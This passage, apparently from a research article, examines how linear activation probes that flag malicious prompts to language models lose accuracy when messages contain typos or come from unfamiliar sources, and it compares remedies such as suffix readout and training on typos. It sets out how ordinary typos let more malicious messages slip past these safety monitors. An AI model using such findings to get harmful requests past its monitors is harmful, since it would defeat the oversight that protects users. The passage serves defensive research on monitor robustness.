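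But users change texts, and the language model determines how far an edit moves the activations. Suppose an activation has length 10 and lies 3 from the probe's boundary. An edit that rotates the activation by an angle θ without changing its length moves it by 2 × 10 × sin(θ/2). A 5° rotation moves it by 0.9, which is too little to flip the prediction. A 43° rotation moves it by 7.3, which flips the prediction only if enough of the movement is towards the boundary.

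David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured such rotations for ordinary typing errors. In three language models, one mistyped letter rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average, with almost no change in length. The effect dropped below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. The probe reads the activation at the end of the message, and a typo ten tokens before the end rotated that activation by only 4.7°. Zenity Labs' summary of the study, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, compares the rotation at the mistyped token with the angle between two unrelated prompts, which is only about 35°. That comparison can mislead because the probe doesn't read the mistyped token.

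### What typos do to a probe

David and colleagues trained a probe on 168,440 texts from 29 data sets to separate malicious messages from harmless ones. Its cross-validated AUC on the original texts was 0.998, meaning that it scored a random malicious message higher than a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. They then added everyday mistakes, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop, averaging 3.3 character edits per message. AUC fell to 0.9925, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs almost quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.75%.

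The damage is clearer at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages. The table gives the share of malicious messages caught.

| Probe | Original text | With typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the end of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| The same, trained on texts with typos | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Reads the end of a fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

Training on typos recovered about 70% of the loss without lowering clean accuracy. The system adds a suffix, a neutral instruction of about 30 tokens, after the user's message. The probe reads the activation at the end of the suffix, where the effect of a typo has faded, and the system removes the suffix before the model answers. A larger classifier reading the same position as the original probe lost 12.5 points, so the position mattered more than the probe's complexity.

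Combining tokens from the whole message also helped, and probes that did this lost at most 0.5 points. In a harsher test with a typo in every second word, a probe that weighted tokens by relevance lost 3.8 points, while one that weighted them equally lost 16.8.

Of the two remedies in the table, the suffix reduces how far a typo moves the activation, so it can help even if the radius stays the same. Training on typos changes the boundary instead. David and colleagues report catch rates and scores rather than distances, so the boundary may have moved further away or turned so that typos push activations along it. The average movement would be a poor guide in any case, because the original probe's median score change for malicious messages was practically zero, but one message in twenty lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

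### When the messages come from another source

Messages from a new source hurt the probe's performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out each data set in turn and tested the probe on it, mean AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.814 before they added any typos. On the seven data sets that contained both kinds of message, the probe caught 38.9% of malicious messages at the 1% threshold, and 47.2% with the suffix.

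The probe with the suffix was nearly immune to typos in the first test, but not on these unfamiliar data sets, where the loss from typos was 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without. It still caught more messages after typos, about 43% against 35%, so its better accuracy partly extends to new sources.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, May 2026) examined the same problem across layers, using nine language models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. The best single-layer probe had an AUC of 0.941 when training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, and 0.842 on a benchmark left out of training. The AUC of a probe that combined margins from all layers fell less, from 0.955 to 0.898.

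They also compared two ways of drawing a boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. One is the usual linear probe, fitted to separate the training prompts. The other, a centroid readout, averages the activations of each class and checks which average is closer to a given prompt's activation. To measure how well each boundary separates the classes, they divided the difference between the average safe and unsafe margins by the spread within each class.

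| Boundary | Separation in training | Separation on the three hardest benchmarks, left out of training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2.80 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Class averages | 1.05 | 0.96 | 95% |

Over all seven benchmarks, the linear boundary kept 43% of its separation. These percentages greatly overstate how good the class averages are, because the two boundaries end up with similar separation. In probes built on only one kind of margin, class averages had an AUC of 0.837 on the three hard benchmarks, compared with 0.825 for linear boundaries. On familiar benchmarks, class averages scored only 0.883, compared with 0.950. The linear boundary's closer fit to the training prompts therefore helped a lot on familiar benchmarks and hurt slightly on the hardest new ones.

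These results show that a large margin on training data is weak evidence about a new source. They don't measure a robust radius, because Sim and Park's linear margins are scores and their test replaces the prompts with different ones instead of altering them slightly.

### Which image results have a counterpart

The certified gains on film reviews are the closest match to the image evidence. Training enlarged the set of changes that provably don't alter the prediction, but it also reduced clean accuracy. The protection depends on the kind of change, just as it depends on the choice of norm, so a certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover an inserted word.

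For probes, the typo experiments resemble tests with random noise. They estimate how often ordinary typos cause an error, but not the smallest number of edits that could cause one. Training on typos helped against typos, as training on noise helps against noise, and did not reduce accuracy on clean text in the one model tested.

None of these studies measures a probe's distances before and after robust training, or checks whether inputs with larger distances survive more typos. Both would be easy to test, because the distance is exact and anyone can record how far each typo moves an activation towards the boundary. The studies also don't test whether certified training helps a text classifier on data from a new source, or whether more data would reduce the loss of clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10.
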